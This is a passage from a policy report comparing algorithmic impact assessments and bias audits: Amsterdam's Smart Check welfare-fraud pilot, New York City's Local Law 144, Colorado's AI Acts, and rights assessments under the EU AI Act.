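The council also called it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications that Smart Check later scored would have been fraudulent, but the model flagged 408. The comparison is a bit unfair to the city, because the model was also meant to detect honest mistakes. But the city responded by taking extra care to show that it used the data responsibly, which didn't address whether the search was worth the intrusion.

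Finally, the council objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The city did publish Smart Check in the register and mention it on the application form. But the elected city council was not asked to vote on the project. Elisabeth IJmker, one of its members, told the reporters that councillors heard of the project only in March 2023, the month in which the city had planned to start the live pilot.

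Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported the project. He said there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal. That may be true, but they also had practical reasons to oppose it, since they or the people they represented would be investigated. Such distrust also exists outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients, which found that even a right of appeal would raise their trust in such systems only slightly.

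The city says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in Smart Check's development. This is accurate for the choice of inputs, but when the city asked the people affected whether the project should go ahead, they clearly said no, and the city continued anyway. The city's own *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* advise project teams to explain from the beginning what citizens can influence. Had the team done so, the council would at least have known whether stopping the project was an option.

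### Bias in the first model

There are many ways to measure whether a model treats groups equally. Amsterdam chose the false positive share:

false positive share = wrongly flagged applicants in a group ÷ all applicants in that group

The city reasoned that the harm falls on people investigated without cause, so every group should bear an equal share of it. The figures Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model show how much depends on this choice.

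| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags among people who should not be flagged) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags among all flags) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against them were more often wrong.

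The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so for non-Dutch applicants it was 53.0% × 33.3%, or 17.7%. If the city had reduced this to the Dutch figure of 13.7% while still flagging 53% of non-Dutch applicants, their false discovery rate would have been about 26%, against almost 40% for Dutch applicants. Investigators would then have had reason to take a flag more seriously if the applicant was non-Dutch. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, no model can equalise all four measures unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

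In May 2022 the city tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

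The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the data

The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in training the model. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the statistical connection between foreign nationality and suspicion, although nationality was not an input to the model.

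Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, the measure the city had chosen. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. De Koning took the result as a reason to continue.

But the correction covered only nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference, which the city didn't know because it hadn't tested for parenthood.

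The computer scientist Hilde Weerts later examined such fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports her conclusion that the methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it. When a developer sets a model to equalise one number, there are also a huge number of ways to do so, many of which may have little to do with why anyone wanted equality.

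### The live pilot

The city says its pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says the live scoring took place between June and August. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal article on protection against risk profiling, describes the procedure in most detail. Fatma Çapkurt is a law lecturer at Leiden and vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that had approved the project.

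Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them. For each flagged application, a staff member answered six questions on a checklist, such as whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested a problem. The answers determined whether the application went to an ordinary income consultant or to an enforcement specialist. Applicants could refuse to have Smart Check process their data, but nobody did. This is weak evidence that they approved, because people who need money have good reason to avoid looking as if they are hiding something.

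The bias came back, this time against other groups. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The reporters also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often.

Accounts of the model's accuracy differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing applications that deserved one. According to Çapkurt, the city's final evaluation concluded that the model chose such applications more effectively than the manual process. Neither conclusion is based on a side-by-side test, because Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot. The staff who reviewed the 408 applications also couldn't serve as an independent comparison, because they knew the model had flagged them.

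The model flagged 26% of applications, while caseworkers used to flag about 7%, although the two percentages may not cover exactly the same population. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56, which the city could have raised, was too low for real applications because the training data contained so many more suspicious cases.

The new bias is harder to interpret, and some of it may have been due to chance. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Even an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one out of seven pilots of this size. If the law presumed the model to be fair, as in the statistical test that Cen and Alur describe, this result alone would probably not overturn that presumption.

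Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the worst kinds. That is a fair criticism of the stated reason, but the city had also promised a system that was fairer than its caseworkers and needed fewer investigations, and the pilot gave little evidence of either.

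The public register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but gives none of the pilot's results. It still includes the claims the city made before the pilot, such as that the model judges applications better than a member of staff does. The public may learn even less about the next system of this kind. A government letter in the 2025–26 papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, allows agencies to withhold all or part of a risk-selection algorithm if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection.

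### What it cost

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract. It warned that the figure was rough because existing teams had done much of the work. The spending comes to about €340 for each application that Smart Check scored in the pilot. The project took more than four years from the first designs to the decision to stop.

The half a million euros is the cost of the whole project, and the city gave no separate figure for the assessments. The sum also seems low. If an experienced member of staff costs the city €100,000 a year, half a million euros would pay for five years of one person's work, but the project needed data scientists, fraud investigators, lawyers and managers.

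Some of the oversight cost the city little. Lighthouse Reports spent eight months on its tests, the kind of unpaid outside work that AI Now had warned about in 2018. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals by group. Lighthouse Reports had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, the arrangement gave outsiders much more than black-box access without disclosing anyone's records, and the tests revealed a bias against parents that the city had missed.

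### Did the oversight work?

This can be read as an example of good oversight. The city tested a system, found that it didn't work as intended, and stopped after 1,582 applications, whereas the childcare algorithm contributed to false accusations for six years. De Koning and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but the alderman, Groot Wassink, refused. He later explained that other parties would have rightly criticised him if a pilot had shown enormous bias. So it probably mattered that he had to answer to an elected council and that journalists were examining the same model.

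On the other reading, the city spent four years and half a million euros before it seriously considered whether the system should exist. The Participation Council had called for the project to end 20 months before the alderman stopped it. The council's proportionality argument didn't depend on how the model performed, so the city could have decided whether to proceed in 2022, before the pilot. IJmker wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to contact welfare recipients in person. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

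The second reading seems stronger to me on timing, although the tests themselves were worth doing.

The alderman stopped the project over possible bias, not proportionality, so his decision didn't vindicate the council's objection. If the pilot had shown equal false positive shares, the city would probably have continued without answering the council's question.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) proposes a procedure that would put this question first. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a human to supervise a government algorithm's individual decisions, and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, for instance because they rely too much on the algorithm's advice. The policies also give agencies a reason to adopt doubtful systems and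 let them blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and present evidence that the planned human review works and that the algorithm improves the decisions people make. If it can't, it may not use the algorithm. Second, the agency must publish the justification and get democratic approval after public review before it uses the algorithm.

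Smart Check would have struggled with both stages. The city relied heavily on human review, with one employee checking each flag, another investigating, and a third making the final decision. It gave staff written instructions and training to stop them from trusting the model too much. But the 2022 test compared the model's flags with experts' judgements, and didn't test whether caseworkers using the model and checklist made better decisions than caseworkers without them. For democratic approval, Green would have wanted the city council to meet before the pilot. The council discussed the evaluation afterwards, in committee and at a technical session in early 2024, and agreed on 17 April to end the project.

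Dutch privacy law also gives human review considerable weight. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling, and Çapkurt concludes that Smart Check probably fell outside the restriction because staff had discretion over each flagged application. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that agencies may profile people without a specific law if they meet five conditions, including meaningful involvement by an official who understands the algorithm. Çapkurt replies that human involvement should be judged by how far the score determines what the official does, not by what the official knows. Green's demand for evidence would require an agency to measure the score's influence.

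One difficulty with Green's proposal is that an agency can't produce evidence about a new system without trying it somewhere. Amsterdam's 2022 test partly solved this problem because it affected no applicants. The city could have repeated that test with the reweighted model on new applications, and had some caseworkers use the checklist while others worked as before. This would have delayed the pilot and required more investigators, but it might have revealed the reversed bias before it affected any applicants.

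The procedure also takes up politicians' time. Amsterdam's council needed several meetings for one algorithm, and the city has many. In October 2023, the city administration told the local court of audit that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The city's entries in the Algorithm Register include a face-comparison system against identity fraud that is listed as "impactful" and in use, but its impact assessment field is empty. The city may have done an assessment without recording it there. Even so, Amsterdam's other algorithms may not all receive the attention that Smart Check did.

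Ending the project also left caseworkers' bias in place. The city's tests had found the manual process biased against women and Dutch nationals, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to that process was a decision too. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

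## New York City and Colorado: assessment duties for private companies

Canada's directive and Amsterdam's Smart Check cover software that governments use. New York City and Colorado passed laws requiring private companies to assess the software they use to make decisions about people. New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

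### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed its bias audit law in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP postponed the start twice while it wrote the detailed rules. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and Data & Society, calls New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

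The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, these are programs that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one vacancy or one applicant.

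The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives a recruiter's opinion the same weight as the software's ranking needs no audit, even if another company must audit the same software because it gives the ranking more weight. Canada's directive covers any system that assists an official's judgement, however much weight the official gives its output.

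### The impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of one calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves on to the next stage. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool screens 600 applicants:

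| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 94 | 47% | 0.94 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

An audit that examined sex and race separately would miss much of the disparity in this example. The impact ratio is 0.89 for women and 0.82 for Black applicants, but 0.70 for Black women. The law requires auditors to report combined groups as well, so the summary would include the 0.70 figure.

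Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example would comply by posting its ratio of 0.70 on its website, and could then keep using the tool unchanged. Other discrimination laws would still apply, but the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would typically need a complaint before investigating.

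The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks good employees. A program that advanced people at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group. By the same formula, Amsterdam's first model would have had a ratio of 0.72 for non-Dutch applicants, if unflagged applications count as selected. The city was mainly concerned about wrong flags, but the ratio would be the same however many of the flags were wrong.

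New York City's audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it wouldn't compare older applicants with younger ones. Consumer Reports' *New Research* cites a tutoring company that settled an EEOC suit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, or fewer than 12 people in the example. This makes statistical sense, because one extra selection in a group of ten changes its rate by ten percentage points. But in the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Cen and Alur add that an employer may exclude data from particular periods if it discloses this. They also note that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence.

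Candidates assessed by a tool have no general right to a human review. The employer's notice must explain how to request one, but the employer has to grant the request only if another law requires it, for instance to accommodate a disability.

### A search of 391 employers' websites

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students took the role of job seekers and looked for employers' audits and notices. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer in October and November 2023, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

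The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 267 of the companies were advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Of those, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and some may have decided that theirs falls outside the law's narrow definition. Others may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Outsiders can't tell these employers apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The law offers no formal way to challenge that answer.

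The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. But audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all public audits available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* also summarises a companion study in which Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who work in the audit industry. The interviewees said that in their experience many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the rule, and that some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before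 the students started.

Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer, and a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fine. A high ratio doesn't guarantee protection from a suit. A lawyer might well advise a client with a bad audit not to publish it, so the published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

The drafters also expected job seekers to pressure employers by avoiding biased tools. The students, who had trained for the search, often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of a company's website. None of the audits they did find contained enough explanation for an applicant to act on. Even a clear report would have lacked a comparison with human recruiters, since no law requires employers to publish how biased their recruiters are. Amsterdam had such a comparison only because the city chose to test its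 own caseworkers.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The audit covered the law's first two years, July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had relied mainly on complaints and had received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services firm.

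The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system with 12 calls to 311, the city's general telephone line, and nine never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Twelve calls are a small sample. A better telephone line would probably not have brought in many more complaints, because rejected applicants usually don't know that software scored them and, if the employer posts no notice, can't know whether one was required.

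DCWP also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union to identify the 32 companies. Because the review covered only companies that had posted audits, it could not catch those that used a tool and posted nothing.

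Sources disagree about how far DCWP's powers go. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no proactive power to investigate or demand records. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely tried it. The review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller's view, since it didn't need a complaint. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) also states that the department's commissioner has subpoena power, although it mostly discusses consumer protection law.

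The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The claim about violations is weak, because the department had hardly looked for any. Its explanation about resources is more plausible, since it licenses more than 45,000 businesses and also enforces the city's laws on paid leave, work schedules and delivery workers' pay. According to Hearing Hearings, an unofficial record of council hearings, DCWP had a headcount of 425 in January 2026, with about 40 enforcement lawyers for all of this work.

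Those lawyers had more valuable cases to work on than ones about hiring tools. The department's settlement with Starbucks over work schedules was worth $38.9 million, about 70 times the maximum fine for a single year-long violation of Local Law 144. With so few complaints about hiring tools, a manager had little reason to move anyone off scheduling cases to work on them.

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. The largest gap in enforcement therefore remains, because handling complaints better does not help DCWP find violators whom nobody reports.

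The department's capacity has grown since then. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In November 2026 WilmerHale advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. A larger staff could read the posted audits more carefully. But to deal with companies that have posted no audits, they would have to find out how much weight each employer gives to a tool's output, which takes much longer than reading a website.

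The law has changed some companies' behaviour despite little enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it uses them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefit depends on how fair those companies' recruiters are.

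### What makes an outside audit useful

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked to older fields for evidence on how to design outside audits of algorithms. They compared 13 audit schemes, from nursing homes to organic food, and collected research on what makes auditors accurate. Local Law 144 meets few of the conditions they identified.

An enforcement agency must first choose whom to audit. Complaints can help it decide. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predict the results of later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems through 311 systems, so an agency that waits for calls may hear least from the applicants the law was meant to protect. Raji and colleagues suggest a national incident reporting system that actively tries to reach these groups.

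The evidence is strongest on who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Raji and colleagues therefore favour having a regulator or accreditation body pick the auditor, or having a central fund pay. In New York City, the employer picks and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company, but still has a conflict of interest, like any second-party reviewer, including the outside reviewers that frontier AI companies hire.

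Every scheme in the comparison gave auditors some access to confidential information, and Raji and colleagues consider the lack of such access the most serious weakness of AI audits. New York's duties apply only to employers, and most employers rent their tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model or training data, which an auditor would need to explain a low ratio. One solution is the method the US standards agency NIST uses for facial recognition. Developers run their models through an interface, so the agency can test them without getting a copy.

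New York doesn't require auditors to be accredited, though the older schemes did wherever the audited company chose and paid a third-party auditor. The lack of common standards matters because even professionals can disagree about the same facts. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed identical conditions differed on how to apply the health code 60% of the time, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. DCWP found one problem and the Comptroller found 17, which suggests that New York needs to train its regulator as well as auditors. Auditors have also asked for changes. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software they built to automate the audits, and find weaknesses in the law's data requirements, impact ratios and coverage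 of demographic groups.

Auditors without a contract need protection as well as access. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Raji and colleagues propose professional standards that would limit auditors' liability and revoke the credentials of those who misuse data. Local Law 144 gives outside investigators no such protection. The Cornell students didn't apply for any jobs, partly because the researchers wanted to protect them from repercussions.

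Someone should have to act on an audit's results. Raji and colleagues want repeated assessments and a central register of results, at least in summary. New York City requires a new audit each year, but it has no register and no duty to fix a biased tool. Publication alone may not be enough, since studies of restaurant inspections disagree on whether publishing them improves hygiene.

Under American accounting law, the public board that inspects audit firms keeps certain defects confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A similar compromise in New York could give an employer with a ratio of 0.70 a year to improve the tool before publishing the results. The employer would then have less reason to hide the audit, although a court might still order it to hand over the first result.

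Raji and colleagues think an audit may work no differently from a first-party audit when the company selects and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and faces few consequences. Local Law 144 is better in one respect, because the city prescribes the calculation. Raji and colleagues draw their evidence from other fields, and they concede that it is selective and that the conditions may depend on one another. For instance, better access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent.

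### Colorado's 2024 Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It would have applied to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, "consequential decisions" about people's access not only to jobs but also to health care, education, housing and other necessities.

The Act gave developers and deployers a duty of reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. A developer had to give deployers documentation on a system's purpose, limits and testing. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year, tell people about the system, and offer an appeal to those it turned down. For its assessment, the deployer would therefore have had information from the developer that employers in New York often lack.

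Only the state attorney general could enforce the Act, and the office could demand a deployer's impact assessment. The assessments didn't have to be public, but the attorney general would have been able to read them and go to court, providing the kind of forum that the Data & Society researchers consider essential. As an indication of the staff this might need, Raji and colleagues note that the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill with similar assessments, called for 75 new posts at the FTC.

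### Delay and repeal

The Act was due to start in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and the legislature then moved the date to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the suit. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to the technology training company Enterprise DNA. By then a bipartisan committee was working on a replacement, which Polis signed on 14 May as Senate Bill 26-189.

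The table compares the two laws, using Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes or is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
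| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Notices to consumers | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed rules by the attorney general | Optional | Mandatory |
| Liability when several companies are at fault | Each may have to pay the full amount | Each pays according to its share of the fault |
| Start | February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Companies must still keep records, and the attorney general remains the only enforcer, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. As of December 2026, the new Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could delay it. Enforcement also depends on the attorney general's rules, and in mid-2026 the legal news site LawFuel reported that the court's stay was delaying them.

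### Was the burden too high?

Companies had objected to the 2024 Act from the beginning. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, they complained about the Act's broad scope, its burden on Colorado businesses that adopt AI, and uncertainty about how to comply. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry also warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. Polis shared some of these concerns. He signed the Act with "reservations", and in his signing letter he criticised its complex compliance regime and its application to unintended discriminatory results.

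The objection to judging results is weaker than it looks, because American employment law already does so. The four-fifths rule is one example.

Cost is a better argument, especially for small firms. Much of the work in an assessment is the same however many people a system affects. If that work takes $20,000 in staff time and legal advice, a company that decides on 10,000 applications a year pays $2 for each, while a firm that decides on 100 pays $200. Raji and colleagues accept that broad audits could be expensive, particularly for startups.

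The Act partly addressed this by exempting deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessment and the risk management programme, provided they didn't train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. A small company that bought ordinary hiring software would have avoided most of the paperwork, but the exemption didn't cover startups that developed such software.

Employers can also cut the cost of audits by sharing the work. New York lets employers that use the same tool pool their data for an audit, and the 18 employers with reports in *Null Compliance* had only 13 different reports between them. But a pooled ratio could look fair even when one employer's own results do not.

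Consumer groups are more concerned about the software's effect on the people it judges. EPIC describes the new law as repealing significant portions of the old one and delaying it again. Consumer Reports argues that hiring software can be wildly inaccurate as well as biased. In one test, a reporter answered an AI interviewer entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. An impact ratio wouldn't reveal that fault if the program were equally bad at judging everyone, but an impact assessment might, because it has to consider the system's purpose and how well it performs.

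No company ever had to complete an assessment under the 2024 Act, so neither side can show what the duty would have cost or prevented. The complaint about uncertainty seems the most convincing, since "reasonable care" is vague and the attorney general didn't have to issue rules to clarify it. But the legislature could have dealt with that without dropping the assessments, by making the rules mandatory, as it did in 2026.

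## The European Union: rights assessments by deployers and supervision by national authorities

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and obliges some of the organisations that use them to assess the effects on people's rights. In July 2026, two months after Colorado's legislature dropped the state's requirement for yearly assessments, EU lawmakers postponed the start of this obligation from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

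High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in products, such as medical devices, that are already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples.

Suppose a software company sells a program that predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and a bank uses it to decide on consumer loans. The company is the provider and must check the program before selling it. The bank is the deployer and must assess how its use of the program could affect applicants. A national market surveillance authority supervises both.

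### The provider checks its own product

The software company has to manage the program's risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, and design it so that people can supervise it. It must also tell the bank about the program's limits. The company does the conformity assessment itself, by checking the program against these requirements. It then signs a declaration and enters the program in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the program before the bank starts using it.

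In its 2021 impact assessment of the law, the European Commission had already proposed internal checks for most high-risk systems outside regulated products, with market surveillance authorities monitoring the systems afterwards. Applicants therefore depend on an authority having the time and skill to find a bad program that is already on sale.

If the software company follows harmonised standards, which are technical rules written by the European standards bodies, the law presumes that its program complies. Without these standards, the company has to decide for itself how representative its data must be, and an authority may later disagree.

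Outside checks are the exception. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones such as facial recognition may need a check by a notified body, a testing organisation approved by a national "notifying authority". For AI in regulated products, the product's safety law determines whether a notified body takes part. The manufacturer can do the check itself if that law allows it and the manufacturer has applied standards that also cover the AI requirements.

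Notified bodies usually charge the companies they assess, so they have the same conflict of interest as New York's bias auditors. But a public authority has to approve and monitor them, which New York does not require for its auditors.

The cost estimates also suggest how thorough a check the Commission had in mind. *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimates a one-off cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the requirements, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance. It puts the cost of auditing a company's quality management at €1,000 to €2,000 per day. At those rates, €7,500 pays for roughly four to seven days of an auditor's time, whereas Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing Amsterdam's welfare model.

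A provider can also decide that a system whose use is listed in Annex III is not high-risk, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, and an authority can ask for the document. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants authorities to apply this exception narrowly so that it doesn't become a loophole. The credit program could not use the exception, because the Act treats any Annex III system that profiles individuals as high-risk.

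### What the bank has to assess

Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for every use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The requirement also applies to any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The credit-scoring rule does not apply to software used to detect financial fraud.

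An ordinary private employer that uses CV-sorting software doesn't have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), although the EU AI Act classifies the software as high-risk. New York's Local Law 144 covers such employers, and Colorado's 2024 Act would have required an assessment from the larger ones. A city like Amsterdam would need a FRIA for a new welfare model such as Smart Check.

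The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page gives the six elements of the assessment. The right-hand column shows what the bank might write.

| Element of Article 27(1) | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system | The program scores every consumer loan application, and a low score normally leads to refusal |
| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | Daily, for three years |
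| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including recent immigrants with short credit histories |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, given the provider's information | The program may underrate immigrants because it has little data on them |
| (e) How human oversight will work, following the instructions for use | A loan officer reviews refusals close to the cut-off |
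| (f) What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend the program, and applicants can complain to a separate office |

The bank could complete all six elements without testing anything. Element (d) requires it to list the risks, but not to report approval rates by group, which even New York's narrow audit would produce. Element (e) requires a description of human oversight, whereas Green would require the bank to show that its loan officers catch the program's mistakes. None of the elements requires the bank to consider whether it needs the program at all, the point on which Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check.

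Banks can at least test for bias more easily than before. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also delayed the high-risk rules, lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The same article specifies that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

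The duty applies to the first use of a system, and the bank must update its answers if they become outdated. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. Thirty small savings banks with the same software could then share most of the work, as employers in New York share audits. But a deployer's assessment is supposed to add information the provider doesn't have, such as who applies for loans at each bank and how often the loan officers overrule the score.

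### The overlap with data protection

The bank will normally also have to do a data protection impact assessment, because it profiles people before deciding whether to lend to them. Under the original Article 27, the FRIA was meant to "complement" this assessment. Since July 2026, the bank may cross-reference the data protection assessment in the FRIA, or copy the relevant parts, instead of answering the same question twice.

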